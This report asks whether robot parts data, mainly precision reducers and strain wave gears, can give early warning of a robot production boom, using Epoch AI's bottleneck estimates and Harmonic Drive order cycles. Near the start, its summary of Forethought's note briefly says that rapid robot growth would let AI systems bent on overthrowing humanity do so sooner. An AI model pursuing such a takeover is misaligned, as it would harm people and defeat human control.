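# Robot component supply chains as leading indicators of automated buildout

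## Robot parts and how their output could run ahead of robot counts

An industrial robot is a machine with several powered joints controlled by a computer program. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Robot makers buy many of the precision gears, motors, sensors and electronics inside the joints from specialist suppliers, who make them well before a trade association or statistics office counts the finished robot. Parts orders, output and trade might therefore show robot production accelerating before counts of finished robots do.

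Part of the interest in such a signal comes from the possibility that robots could speed up their own production. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a feedback loop that could start once AI can automate human labour. Robots and automated factories would build more and better robots and factories, at a rising rate. Forethought pictures many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than single robots copying themselves, so this growth would have to pass through the parts industry. Forethought argues that the speed matters because a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and because AI systems that set out to overthrow humanity could do it sooner. It calls the note rough and has limited confidence in it.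 Still, if anything like this began, a government that relied on an annual robot count would find out late.

### Inside one joint

A motor drives the elbow of a factory robot arm. The robot controller, a computer with drive electronics, calculates the angle the elbow should have at each moment and feeds current to the motor. An encoder on the motor shaft measures the actual angle, and the controller continually corrects the difference. A motor controlled with this kind of feedback is called a servo motor.

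Electric motors work best when they spin fast, but a fast motor of modest size produces little torque (turning force), and a robot's elbow needs to turn slowly with high torque. A reducer, a gear unit between the motor and the joint, converts speed into torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions per minute turns the elbow at 30, and the torque rises almost a hundredfold, with some lost to friction. *Compact Gearboxes for Modern Robotics* (López García, Crispel and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical ratio in industrial robots above 40 to 1. It also notes that the reducer divides the load's effective inertia at the motor by the square of the ratio. At 100 to 1 that is a factor of 10,000, so a small motor can control a heavy forearm without being much disturbed by its movement.

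Some joints also have a torque sensor on the output side, which measures how hard the joint is pushing. It is useful when a robot works next to people or handles fragile objects. Suppliers also sell the whole drive as one unit, called an actuator. Tech Briefs Media Group's *Rotary Series Elastic Actuator* (2014) describes one for a humanoid robot that combines a brushless motor, a gear reduction, several sensors and a spring for sensing torque in a single housing. The robot has one such unit for every direction in which it can move.

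Most hopes for an early indicator rest on the reducer because of its precision. Ordinary gears have play, meaning the output can move slightly while the input stands still. López García and colleagues list planetary gearheads with 4 to 6 arcminutes of play (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). At the end of a one-metre arm, that is between 1.2 and 1.7 millimetres, too much for a good deal of assembly work. The two gear types that hold play to about one arcminute, or 0.3 millimetres at the same distance, are standard in industrial robots and much less common in other industries. A rise in output of these precision reducers might therefore be evidence of a rise in robot production, while a rise in camera output is almost no evidence because cameras, like bearings, go into almost everything.

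Engineers choose among three kinds.

In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. The units that López García and colleagues compared were more than 90% efficient. Early industrial robots used planetary reducers widely, but most factory arms no longer do because there is too much play between the gear teeth. Humanoids now use them. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid that can also roll on wheels and has planetary gears with ratios of only 16 to 72.

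In a strain wave gear, or harmonic reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring at two opposite places. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, say 200 against 202, so each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn. Many teeth engage at once, which almost eliminates play. One unit in the review weighs 1.1 kilograms and withstands peak torques of 204 newton-metres. However, friction wastes much of the power at high speeds and light loads.

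In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring, and the disc turns slightly backwards with each wobble. Most robot versions put a planetary stage in front, and the best-known design is called an RV reducer. It is heavy and very stiff, and it survives shocks. A Nabtesco RV unit weighing 3.8 kilograms twists by one arcminute under 61 newton-metres, while the strain wave gears in the same review twist that far under 9 to 17 newton-metres.

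*Fault Diagnosing of Cycloidal Gear Reducer Using Statistical Features of Vibration Signal* reports that about 75% of industrial robot joints use cycloidal drives and about 20%, at the wrists, use strain wave gears. Collaborative robots, the light arms built to work beside people, use strain wave gears in every joint, and almost all of these robots have at least six, as the trade publication The Robot Report noted during an earlier boom.

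A typical factory arm has six joints, and a humanoid has far more. The robot in *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024), a joint project of the Japanese company KHI and the research bodies AIST and CNRS, has 30 without counting the hands: six in each leg, seven in each arm, and four in the torso and neck. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 20 to 40 reducers per humanoid in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI.

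Reducer data give humanoids more weight than robotic arms because humanoids have more joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. At 30 joints per humanoid and six per arm, humanoids made up under 3% of these robots but had about 12% of the joints. If humanoid output doubled while arm output stayed the same, the number of robots made would rise by less than 3% and demand for joints by about 12%. A humanoid boom would therefore be easier to see in parts data than in a combined robot count. But about 80,000 extra factory arms would raise demand for joints by the same 12%, and the total alone would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

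### From the order to the published count

Suppose a car maker orders forty robot arms. The robot maker checks its stock and orders the missing motors, controllers and reducers, including up to 240 reducers at six per arm. The reducer supplier makes and ships them. The robot maker then assembles and tests the arms and ships them to the car plant, and some time later they appear in a published count.

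The physical lead is the time from parts output to finished robot, and it may not be positive. A robot maker with a full parts store can raise production at once and reorder afterwards, so robot output rises before parts output does. Robot orders come before both. The 日本ロボット工業会's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), the quarterly statistics of the Japan Robot Association, lists robot orders, production and shipments separately, and they can move very differently. In the third quarter of 2026, members' orders rose 36.1% in units on a year earlier, while production rose 8.2% and shipments 5.4%. Where robot orders are published this promptly, parts data have to outperform them as well as shipments as an early indicator.

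The interval also changes over time. Yoshii (2026), in *Machinery Order Backlogs Reach a Record High*, sorted Japanese machinery of all kinds by the time between order and sale and found that the slower kinds have gained share, which has lengthened the average wait. Yoshii concludes that orders have become a less useful leading indicator as backlogs have grown, and recommends watching sales and backlogs as well. Output has the reverse problem when a supplier is at full capacity, because it stays flat however fast orders climb.

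Quarterly figures also have a lead over the annual world count because they are published sooner. The International Federation of Robotics released its worldwide figures for 2025 on 24 September 2026, some twenty months after the January installations and about fifteen months after the average one. The Japan Robot Association published its figures 22 days after the end of the quarter. Companies are nearly as quick. 绿的谐波's *2026年第三季度报告（更正后）* (2026), the third-quarter report of the Suzhou strain wave gear maker known in English as Leaderdrive, was out in a corrected version by 2 November. The activity in a quarterly figure is therefore two to three months old on average at publication, which puts the figure roughly a year ahead of the annual world count, in addition to any physical lead.

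Much of that year has nothing to do with parts, though. On the same 2 November, 中财网's *绿的谐波3Q收入增56% 工业与人形机器人双轮驱动* (2026), an item on a Chinese investor site, already gave Chinese industrial robot output for January to September: 795,000 units, up 29.1%. Against a robot count that fast, the publication lead of a parts maker's quarterly report is about zero. (The Chinese figure for nine months also exceeds the 655,000 installations that the International Federation of Robotics forecasts for the entire world in 2026, so the two can hardly be counting the same machines.)

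### Where the parts go

Every part that a country's factories finish has to go somewhere, and the possibilities are few enough to write down:

parts output = (parts per robot × robots to be assembled later) + change in stocks + other uses + spares + net exports

Only the number of robots matters here, but any other term on the right-hand side can change parts output even if the number of robots built stays the same.

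The number of parts per robot depends on design, and designs change. RHP Friends drives some of its joints with linear actuators, which its designers prefer to gear reducers for their stiffness and shock resistance, so a robot with 30 joints may need fewer than 30 reducers. *X2-N* uses gears with so little friction that motor current gives a good reading of torque, so its makers left out the extra torque sensors. If many firms did the same, sales of torque sensors could stagnate during a humanoid boom. The mix of robots matters as much. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites a forecast by China Insights Consultancy that shipments of harmonic reducers for robots in China will grow from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, about 72% a year. The International Federation of Robotics expects worldwide installations of industrial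 robots to grow by 9% in 2026 and by about 7% a year from then to 2029. Shipping parts a few months before the robots are installed could not explain such a large difference in growth. If both forecasts came true, most of the new reducers would have to go into humanoids or other machines that need many of them.

Stocks of parts are the most misleading item, because they rise and fall with expectations. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that dominated the market for strain wave gears for decades, told its shareholders in *2022年度 株主通信* (2023) that orders had dropped after a year in which customers had eagerly ordered ahead. Those advance orders had looked like demand for robots. Such swings in orders tend to grow as they pass from customers back to suppliers, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

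As for other uses, Harmonic Drive Systems' *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual filing, names machine tools, measuring equipment, satellites, medical devices and vehicles.

Reducers fail when their teeth break, bearings wear or surfaces pit, and making spares to replace them raises output without adding robots. The world's factories now have five million industrial robots, or about 30 million joints at six per robot. If owners replaced 1% of the reducers in those joints in a year (an assumed figure), they would need 300,000, as many as go into 50,000 new arms. That many arms is about 8% of a year's installations, and demand for spares would grow as the stock of robots ages.

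Net exports cancel out worldwide but distort any one country's figures. Harmonic Drive Systems' Shanghai subsidiary imports the company's products and sells them in China. Those gears count as Japanese output but end up in Chinese machines. A Chinese robot boom could therefore show up first in Japanese gear output, and a Chinese switch to domestic gears could reduce that output while the boom continued.

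A single company's sales also reflect its market share and prices. 绿的谐波 reported that third-quarter sales rose 56.1% from a year earlier. It attributed the increase to a larger share of the industrial robot business, a steep rise in sales for humanoids and similar AI-driven robots, better efficiency and added capacity. Sales won from rivals are not evidence that more robots are being built, and the company's report does not separate them from the rest of the increase.

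### The arithmetic of lead

Assume for the moment that none of this interferes, and that parts output follows exactly the path that robot output will follow some months later. Call the total lead L, physical and publication lead together, and let robot output double every T months. The parts series then stands ahead of the robot series by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A lead is useful mainly when growth is fast. The table uses the doubling times that Denain and Rivière estimate from production between 2022 and 2025. It also includes a doubling time of about a year, which Forethought tentatively suggests for the first doublings of self-replicating robots. The three-month lead is an assumption about the physical supply chain. The fifteen-month lead adds the year by which quarterly parts data precede an annual world count of robots.

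| Robots | Doubling time (months) | Factor at a 3-month lead | Factor at a 15-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 10 | 1.23 | 2.83 |
| Self-replicating robots, hypothetical | about 12 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| Robotic arms | 98 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

A three-month lead puts the parts series 41% ahead for humanoids, which is easy to detect, but only 2% ahead for arms. That is too small to detect, since the growth rates of production and shipments in the Japanese figures above differ by almost three percentage points for the same firms in the same quarter. The last column shows a much larger advantage, but most of it comes from the slowness of the annual count. A statistics office could gain the same months by counting robots every quarter.

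If everyone already knows that humanoid output doubles every six months, a 41% lead in parts output adds no information, because anyone can get the same number by extending the robot series by three months. Parts data become useful when the doubling time changes. Forethought similarly distinguishes steady doubling from acceleration, in which the doubling time shrinks. With fixed technology, robots that build robots grow in number at a constant rate, and that rate rises only as robots become easier to make.

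Suppose the doubling time for both parts and robot output drops from T₁ to T₂, and the change reaches parts L months earlier. When robot output starts to accelerate, parts output will be 2^(L/T₂ − L/T₁) times its old trend. If the doubling time for robot arms fell from 98 months to 24, annual growth would rise from about 9% to 41%, a very large change for that industry. Yet with a three-month lead, parts output would be only 7% above trend when robot output began to accelerate. For humanoids, a fall from six months to four would put parts output 19% above trend with the same lead.

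Noise also affects measurements of acceleration more than measurements of growth. Growth is the difference between two readings, while acceleration is the difference between two growth rates, so it needs at least three readings and counts the middle one twice. If each reading carries an independent error of the same size, the error in the acceleration is √3, or about 1.7, times the error in the growth. Monthly data help because three readings arrive within a quarter, whereas three annual readings take years, but single months are erratic enough that many would be needed.

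### Three tests for a component series

A parts series meant to give early warning has to be judged on its record, starting with whether it turned before robot counts did. The test should use the figures as they were available at the time, so a series that leads only after later revisions fails. The series should also have turned before the quickest robot series available, including robot orders where they are published.

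The parts series can also give false alarms. Suppose that a true acceleration has a 5% chance of starting in any given year, that the series always jumps when one starts, and that it also jumps in 20% of the other years. These numbers are invented, but they are not unreasonable for an industry with regular investment booms. About one jump in five would then coincide with a true acceleration. A record of turning early is therefore worth little without a count of the times the series rose and no lasting acceleration followed.

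Finally, a rise in component orders can be hard to trace to robots. Harmonic Drive Systems expects its orders to keep recovering in the 2026 financial year. In its filing, the company attributes this to investment in automation, data centres and equipment for making advanced chips. It describes the market for AI robots as still in its infancy, with adoption slower than it had assumed in 2024. Its orders could therefore rise early and steeply with very little demand from humanoid makers.

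## Which parts would run short first, by Epoch AI's 2026 estimates

A component series behaves differently once the component is scarce, so anyone using the series needs to know which parts would run short first in a robot boom. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated this by dividing the world's annual output of each part by the number used in one robot of a given type. This gives a ceiling on how many robots of that type factories could build in a year from existing output of the part. The part with the lowest ceiling is the bottleneck.

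In this calculation, robots get every unit of the part, leaving none for machine tools, cars or anything else, so the real ceilings are lower. Denain and Rivière also assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots.

### Present output and the ceilings

The distance to a ceiling depends on current production, which Denain and Rivière estimate for five types of robot. The growth rates in the last column follow from their doubling times.

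| Robots | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 | 300% |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 | 29% |

Denain and Rivière have little confidence in the humanoid trend. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. They find the quadruped trend more reliable because it comes from demand for inspection, security and surveillance. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

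Precision reducers would run short before motors, screws, torque sensors and encoders, which would become a problem only when humanoid output reached the millions. Many other parts are made in such large numbers that their supply would not limit humanoid production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras, 31 billion miniature sensors and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras.

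Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. They also make about 2 million RV and other cycloidal reducers, which is enough for 500,000 humanoids at four each. Output of strain wave gears is about 12 million. The ceiling of one million humanoids for these gears implies twelve per robot, for a total of 22 reducers of all types in each robot.

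| Part | Ceiling (humanoids a year) | Multiple of 2025 output | Months to reach it at a six-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 30 |
| RV and other cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 30 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 63 | 36 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 78 | 38 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 78 | 38 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 | 39 |
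| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 | 156 | 44 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 234 | 47 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 | 49 |

The ceiling for servo motors is nine times the ceiling for planetary reducers. If humanoid output doubled every six months, it would rise from the lower ceiling to the higher one in 19 months. If it doubled every two years, that would take more than six years. Several parts could therefore run short at almost the same time in a very fast boom. The order in which parts would run short after the reducers is also uncertain, because public data on these parts are scarce and Denain and Rivière think their output figures are probably too low.

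Quadrupeds compete with humanoids for the same gears. The supply of planetary reducers would limit production to 750,000 quadrupeds, and the supply of strain wave gears would limit it to 1.5 million. These ceilings imply that each robot uses four planetary reducers and eight strain wave gears, or three gears per leg. The lower ceiling is nine times the 2025 output of quadrupeds, which would reach it in about 32 months at a ten-month doubling time. Humanoids and quadrupeds could not both reach their ceilings, since each ceiling assumes that one type of robot gets the entire supply.

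A bigger difficulty is that factory arms already seem to take nearly all the cycloidal reducers made. If 75% of their joints have cycloidal drives, the share reported in *Fault Diagnosing of Cycloidal Gear Reducer*, then 570,000 six-jointed arms need about 2.6 million. Denain and Rivière think the world makes 2 million. Some arms have fewer than six joints and so need fewer drives, and either estimate could be off. A humanoid maker who wanted four reducers per robot would have to outbid the arm makers, wait for new plants or choose another gear.

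Using another gear in place of RV reducers seems feasible. *行業概覽* (2026), the industry chapter of the draft Hong Kong prospectus from Laifual, a Chinese strain wave gear maker, places RV reducers in the bases and shoulders of industrial robots and about 20 strain wave gears in a humanoid. The supply of strain wave gears is critical for building such a humanoid, and the limit on RV reducer supply doesn't apply.

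### Are there 12 million strain wave gears a year?

Denain and Rivière give 12 million as a round number and keep the sources in a separate spreadsheet. 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026), a summary of a broker's report, puts Harmonic Drive Systems' 2026 capacity at 3.47 million strain wave gearboxes. It also lists 1 million in added capacity for Leaderdrive when its new plants open and a total of 800,000 for Laifual after its expansion. Together these come to about 5.3 million, excluding Leaderdrive's existing plants and all smaller makers. Schaeffler, a German supplier not on this list, has delivered more than 2 million in ten years, according to The Robot Report, an average of more than 200,000 a year.

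Output can also fall short of capacity. Harmonic Drive Systems' *2027年３月期 第1四半期 決算説明資料* (2026), a results presentation, gives sales of ¥59.6 billion for the year to March 2026. Laifual's prospectus reports that a Tokyo supplier, evidently the same company, sold 60,000 gears for robots in China in 2025 for 115 million yuan, or about ¥40,000 each. At that price, ¥59.6 billion would equal 1.5 million gears, even if the company sold only gears. It may well charge less elsewhere or for smaller sizes, but the gap between 1.5 million and 3.47 million is large.

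The prospectus also allows an estimate of how many strain wave gears go into robots, using market data from a study that Laifual paid China Insights Consultancy to do. According to the study, the 1.4 million gears shipped for robots in China in 2025 were worth 1.3 billion yuan, in a world market worth 3.3 billion yuan. If gears cost the same everywhere, robots worldwide received about 3.5 million. If the gears sold outside China cost as much as the Japanese ones, the total was about 2.4 million. *绿的谐波* (Changjiang Securities, 2025) gives the Chinese data some independent support. It cites the research firm GGII for a demand of 783,700 strain wave gears in Chinese industrial robots in 2024, close to the prospectus's figure of 800,000.

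Machines other than robots may explain much of the remaining difference. Global Times puts the whole Chinese market for strain wave gears at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025, almost three times the prospectus's figure for robots. If other machines took the same share of gears worldwide, total output would be between 7 and 10 million. The two market estimates may not cover the same products, but the ratio is believable because industrial robots accounted for only about 30% of sales at Harmonic Drive Systems in April to June 2026. So 12 million might be a fair estimate of capacity for all uses, with robots taking roughly a quarter.

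The next table recalculates the ceiling with lower supply figures and different numbers of gears per robot. Denain and Rivière's ceiling implies 12 gears per robot, and Laifual's figure is 20. The low figure of five comes from *Humanoid Robotics*, an investor newsletter by calypsoresearch, and is for cheap models from the Chinese maker Unitree.

| Strain wave gears a year | 5 per humanoid | 12 per humanoid | 20 per humanoid |
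|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million (Denain and Rivière) | 2,400,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| 5.3 million (three makers' reported capacity) | 1,050,000 | 440,000 | 260,000 |
| 3 million (approximate use in robots) | 600,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |

If the supply is 5.3 million strain wave gears and each robot uses twelve, strain wave gears run short before planetary or RV reducers, so the ranking of the three types is not secure. But even the lowest ceiling in the table is nine times the humanoid output of 2025, and if growth is fast, an error in supply has only a modest effect on timing. At the 2025 pace, output doubles twice a year, so a fourfold error in supply moves the shortage by one year.

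Other capacity estimates are no more reliable. calypsoresearch expects humanoids in 2028 to need about three times the world's current capacity for strain wave gears. Its forecasts for individual manufacturers total 7.9 million gears, which implies current capacity of about 2.6 million, less than the figure reported for Harmonic Drive Systems alone. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, told the US Commerce Department that estimates of component demand are speculative because humanoids have no standard bill of materials and supply-chain data are poor.

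### Different humanoids, different gears

Laifual's prospectus illustrates the problem with bills of materials. It says each humanoid uses about 20 strain wave gears, but it also says humanoids took 11% of the 1.4 million gears shipped in China in 2025. China shipped about 15,200 humanoids that year, which works out to about ten gears each. The forecast for 2030 works out to about 15 each. From 2025 to 2030, the number of humanoids grows 72-fold and the number of gears for them grows about 110-fold, so the gear forecast depends partly on a guess about how many gears future designs will use.

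Hands could change the count most. Denain and Rivière's humanoid is a low- to mid-range model without very dexterous hands. They estimate that adding very dexterous hands could multiply demand for reducers by three or more, and that Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* counts 28 actuators in the body of Optimus and 50 across both hands. Adding 50 reducers to the 22 in Denain and Rivière's humanoid multiplies demand by 3.3, and adding 100 multiplies it by 5.5. If demand for every type tripled, the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids would drop to about 170,000.

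Finger gears are much smaller than elbow gears, however, and plants that make elbow gears may not be able to switch to finger gears. Some hands also need fewer gears. 央广网's *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发* (2026) describes two product lines from the Shenzhen company Zhaowei, one with a power unit in each finger joint and a simpler one in which linkages let fewer motors move the fingers. Denain and Rivière expect that robots in the first large markets, such as warehouses and light manufacturing, won't need full dexterity, and point out that better software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise work.

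Elsewhere in the body, planetary gears can replace strain wave gears. With a low gear ratio, an outside force can turn the joint backwards, so a leg gives a little when the robot lands from a jump. But the motor has to be larger and draw current continuously to hold a position. According to calypsoresearch, Optimus has 14 joints with strain wave gears and 14 with roller screws, whereas Unitree's G1 and H1 have planetary gears in every joint. (The same newsletter also says the G1 has about five strain wave gears, so its counts need some caution.) In *ロボット向けアクチュエータを開発* (2026), the Japanese bearing maker NSK announced an actuator with a low-ratio planetary gear for wrists, elbows and the legs of quadrupeds, and said it aims to sell the actuator by fiscal 2027. Laifual expects humanoids to have strain wave gears in their wrists and elbows, among other joints.

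Strain wave gears may come to be made from different materials or by different methods. Harmonic Drive Systems and NPR-Riken agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin version. Schaeffler forms its gears to shape and plans to start producing them at scale for humanoids in Germany in 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Either approach could add millions of gears without any new steel-cutting machines, in which case a production ceiling calculated from today's plants would be too low.

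If humanoid output doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 while the average number of strain wave gears per robot fell from 14 to five, demand for the gears would fall 29%, from 1.4 million to 1 million. If the average instead rose from five to 14, demand would nearly triple with no growth in robot output. No design has won yet, since humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* calls strain wave, planetary, cycloidal and low-ratio drives "all co-dominant". A shortage makes a switch more likely because it raises the price of the scarce part, so demand for a part can stop tracking robot output just when that part becomes the bottleneck.

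Adding up all types of reducer helps, because a strain wave gear removed from a joint is usually replaced by a planetary one. The total still misses a switch to roller screws, which need no reducer. A count of complete actuators would include those with reducers and those with roller screws, but most humanoid makers design or closely integrate their own actuators, as McKinsey notes, and few of those would appear in any supplier's sales.

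### How fast reducer output could grow

Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 reasonable minimums, in line with existing plans. That would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared, they think output could plausibly rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

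Epoch AI's scenario assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027 and covers the following three years. A tenfold increase over that period requires output to grow 2.2-fold a year, and a thirtyfold increase requires 3.1-fold. In Epoch AI's historical comparisons, US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank production grew 4.5-fold. World production of first-person-view drones grew only 1.3-fold a year after the invasion of Ukraine. At the top of the range, gear makers would therefore have to increase output faster than the US increased fighter production during the war.

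Denain and Rivière think this is possible because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and don't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins, invest heavily and are close to their customers. Robot factories would take six to nine months to set up at best in China, and usually more than two years in the West. Allowing for both parts supply and factory setup times, Denain and Rivière consider an annual production rate of 5 to 10 million humanoids plausible at the end of 2030, and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

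McKinsey is more worried about strain wave gears. Making them takes dedicated tools and measuring equipment, and customers test suppliers for a long time before approving them. calypsoresearch estimates that approving a completely new maker takes about five years, including 18 to 24 months for the steel of the flexible cup. If that is right, existing makers would have to do nearly all of a three-year expansion because new entrants would arrive too late.

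Denain and Rivière agree with McKinsey that cameras, bearings and batteries are no obstacle, but they differ on two of the tightest parts. McKinsey considers roller screws an even greater risk than strain wave gears, although the ceiling for roller screws is three times that for planetary reducers, and it regards cycloidal drives as easier to scale up. They differ partly because Denain and Rivière count what factories make now, while McKinsey assesses how quickly qualified suppliers could make more. McKinsey also looks further up the supply chain, and rates motors as low risk but the rare-earth magnets inside them as high risk, because China does about 90% of the processing.

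According to McKinsey, most suppliers still have little reason to build dedicated production lines for humanoids. They would need predictable orders for several years, stable designs and common interfaces, and humanoid makers cannot yet offer all three.

### What output shows during a shortage

Output follows orders only until suppliers reach full capacity:

parts output = min(demand, capacity)

If a supplier can make at most 100,000 gears a month, its output can rise with orders from 60,000 to 100,000. Output stays at 100,000 when orders reach 150,000 and then 200,000, and would remain there if orders fell back to 120,000. Output data would therefore not show the increase in orders above 100,000 or the later drop.

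If the supplier is adding plants, output keeps growing, but only as fast as the plants can be built. Output that doubles in two years grows about 41% a year, whether humanoid makers want to double theirs every six months or every eighteen. China's output of robot reducers rose 44.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to official statistics reported by 央广网. This increase could come from growing demand in an industry with spare capacity or from new plants in an industry already running at full capacity.

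Delivery times help tell these apart. If orders exceed output by 50,000 a month for six months, the backlog reaches 300,000 gears, and a new customer waits three months. According to Laifual's prospectus, leading suppliers deliver in three to four weeks, so a shortage of that size would be obvious.

Prices are harder to interpret. The number of strain wave gears shipped for robots in China grew 17.2% a year from 2021 to 2025, while their total value grew only 8.9% a year. The average price therefore fell about 7% a year, which does not suggest a shortage. The forecast to 2030 has the price falling at about the same rate while shipments grow almost fifteenfold, so it assumes that supply will keep up. However, customers switching to cheaper suppliers can lower the average price even if every maker is raising prices. In 2025, Laifual's own gears sold for about 570 yuan and the Japanese ones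 for about 1,900. A price index for a single model would be a better guide.

Plans for new plants show where suppliers expect a shortage, but actual output can fall short of those plans. 富临精工, a Chinese parts maker, has signed an agreement for a plant planned to make 2 million robot joints a year, but it is delivering only small batches. Japan's economy ministry approved a subsidy for Harmonic Drive Systems' ¥8.1 billion expansion of reducer production, but withdrew the approval in August 2025.

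Order backlogs respond to demand sooner than plant construction does. Harmonic Drive Systems received orders worth ¥24.1 billion in April to June 2026 against sales of ¥16.7 billion, while its capital spending was 77% lower than a year earlier. But long waits also encourage customers to place early and duplicate orders, which they can cancel when deliveries speed up.

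## The reducer order booms of 2017–2018 and 2021–2022

Twice in the past decade, orders at Harmonic Drive Systems at least tripled within a year and then collapsed. The company published its orders and sales every quarter, so its orders can be compared with counts of finished robots to see which turned first in each boom.

### Orders, sales and robots

Harmonic Drive Systems took orders worth ¥7.8 billion in the last quarter of 2016, a record at the time. Orders rose to ¥13.8 billion in the first quarter of 2017 and ¥18.0 billion in the second, which was three times the level of the third quarter of 2016.

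The table compares Harmonic Drive Systems' orders and sales with shipments by members of the Japan Robot Association (JARA). The yen figures are for the Japanese parent company alone, because the group accounts began to include a German subsidiary in April 2017, which inflated the group's growth. About a tenth of the orders were for motorised products, not bare gears. Some quarterly figures are calculated from growth rates that the company published later.

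| Quarter | Gear orders (¥ billion) | Gear sales (¥ billion) | Orders ÷ sales | Robots shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2017 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 46,952 |
| Apr–Jun 2017 | 18.0 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 55,140 |
| Jul–Sep 2017 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 56,258 |
| Oct–Dec 2017 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 52,692 |
| Jan–Mar 2018 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 56,811 |
| Apr–Jun 2018 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 56,778 |
| Jul–Sep 2018 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 0.5 | 51,619 |
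| Oct–Dec 2018 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 49,970 |
| Jan–Mar 2019 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 43,089 |
| Apr–Jun 2019 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 42,541 |
| Jul–Sep 2019 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 46,161 |

Gear orders fell 85% from the first quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2019, while robot shipments fell 24%. Gear sales peaked three quarters after orders did and then fell by more than half within six months.

The second boom began in late 2020. Orders at Harmonic Drive Systems rose from ¥7.6 billion in October to December 2020 to ¥21.5 billion in July to September 2021, about twice the company's sales, then slipped to ¥19.2 billion the next quarter. The group's annual sales kept rising and reached ¥71.5 billion in the year to March 2023, according to the company. Group sales then fell 21% in April to December 2023, and operating profit fell 92% (Harmonic Drive Systems, *2024年３月期 第３四半期決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)*, 2024).

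A cycle in reducer orders can be almost invisible in a diversified company's group sales. Nabtesco, which makes RV reducers along with many other products, had group sales of ¥282 billion in 2017, ¥295 billion in 2018 and ¥290 billion in 2019.

### Which turned first

Gear orders first fell below their year-earlier level in April to June 2018, one quarter before robot shipments did. In that quarter, when gear orders almost halved, robot orders were still 6.7% higher than a year earlier and robot production was 3.0% higher (JARA, 2018). By October to December, according to JARA, robot orders were down 15.7% and production was down 8.3%, so gear orders led both by one or two quarters. The German robot maker KUKA fits this timing. Its orders fell 6.8% in July to September while its sales rose 6.6%, according to its *Quarterly release for 3rd quarter 2018* (2018).

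Gear sales turned down much later. They peaked in October to December 2018, when robot shipments had already been falling for two quarters, and were still level with the previous year in January to March 2019. They did not fall clearly below it until April to June, three quarters after robot shipments did. The company was still filling old orders from newly enlarged factories. In this downturn, gear output would have been a lagging indicator of robot production.

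The one-quarter lead of gear orders may also be partly luck. Harmonic Drive Systems' *第1四半期受注高・売上高実績（単体）について* (2018) attributed the first fall in orders to excess stocks of small industrial robots, above all in China, and to customers adjusting orders they had placed in advance. The fall in robot shipments came mainly from welding robots, which accounted for 2,304 of the 2,722-robot drop in JARA members' shipments between October to December 2017 and the same quarter of 2018. Shipments of assembly robots, many of which are small, rose 6.9%. Robohub's *2018 industrial robot sales barely eke out year-over-year gain* (2019) attributed much of the worldwide slowdown to weak car sales. The fall in gear orders therefore correctly signalled a decline in robots generally, but partly for reasons specific to small robots and their stocks.

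The upturns are harder to date. Gear orders rose 78% in January to March 2017, and robot shipments rose 17% in April to June. This again suggests a lead of one quarter, although one pair of quarters is not enough to rule out a seasonal pattern. Worldwide robot sales rose 30% in 2017, but the annual count cannot show when in the year the upturn began.

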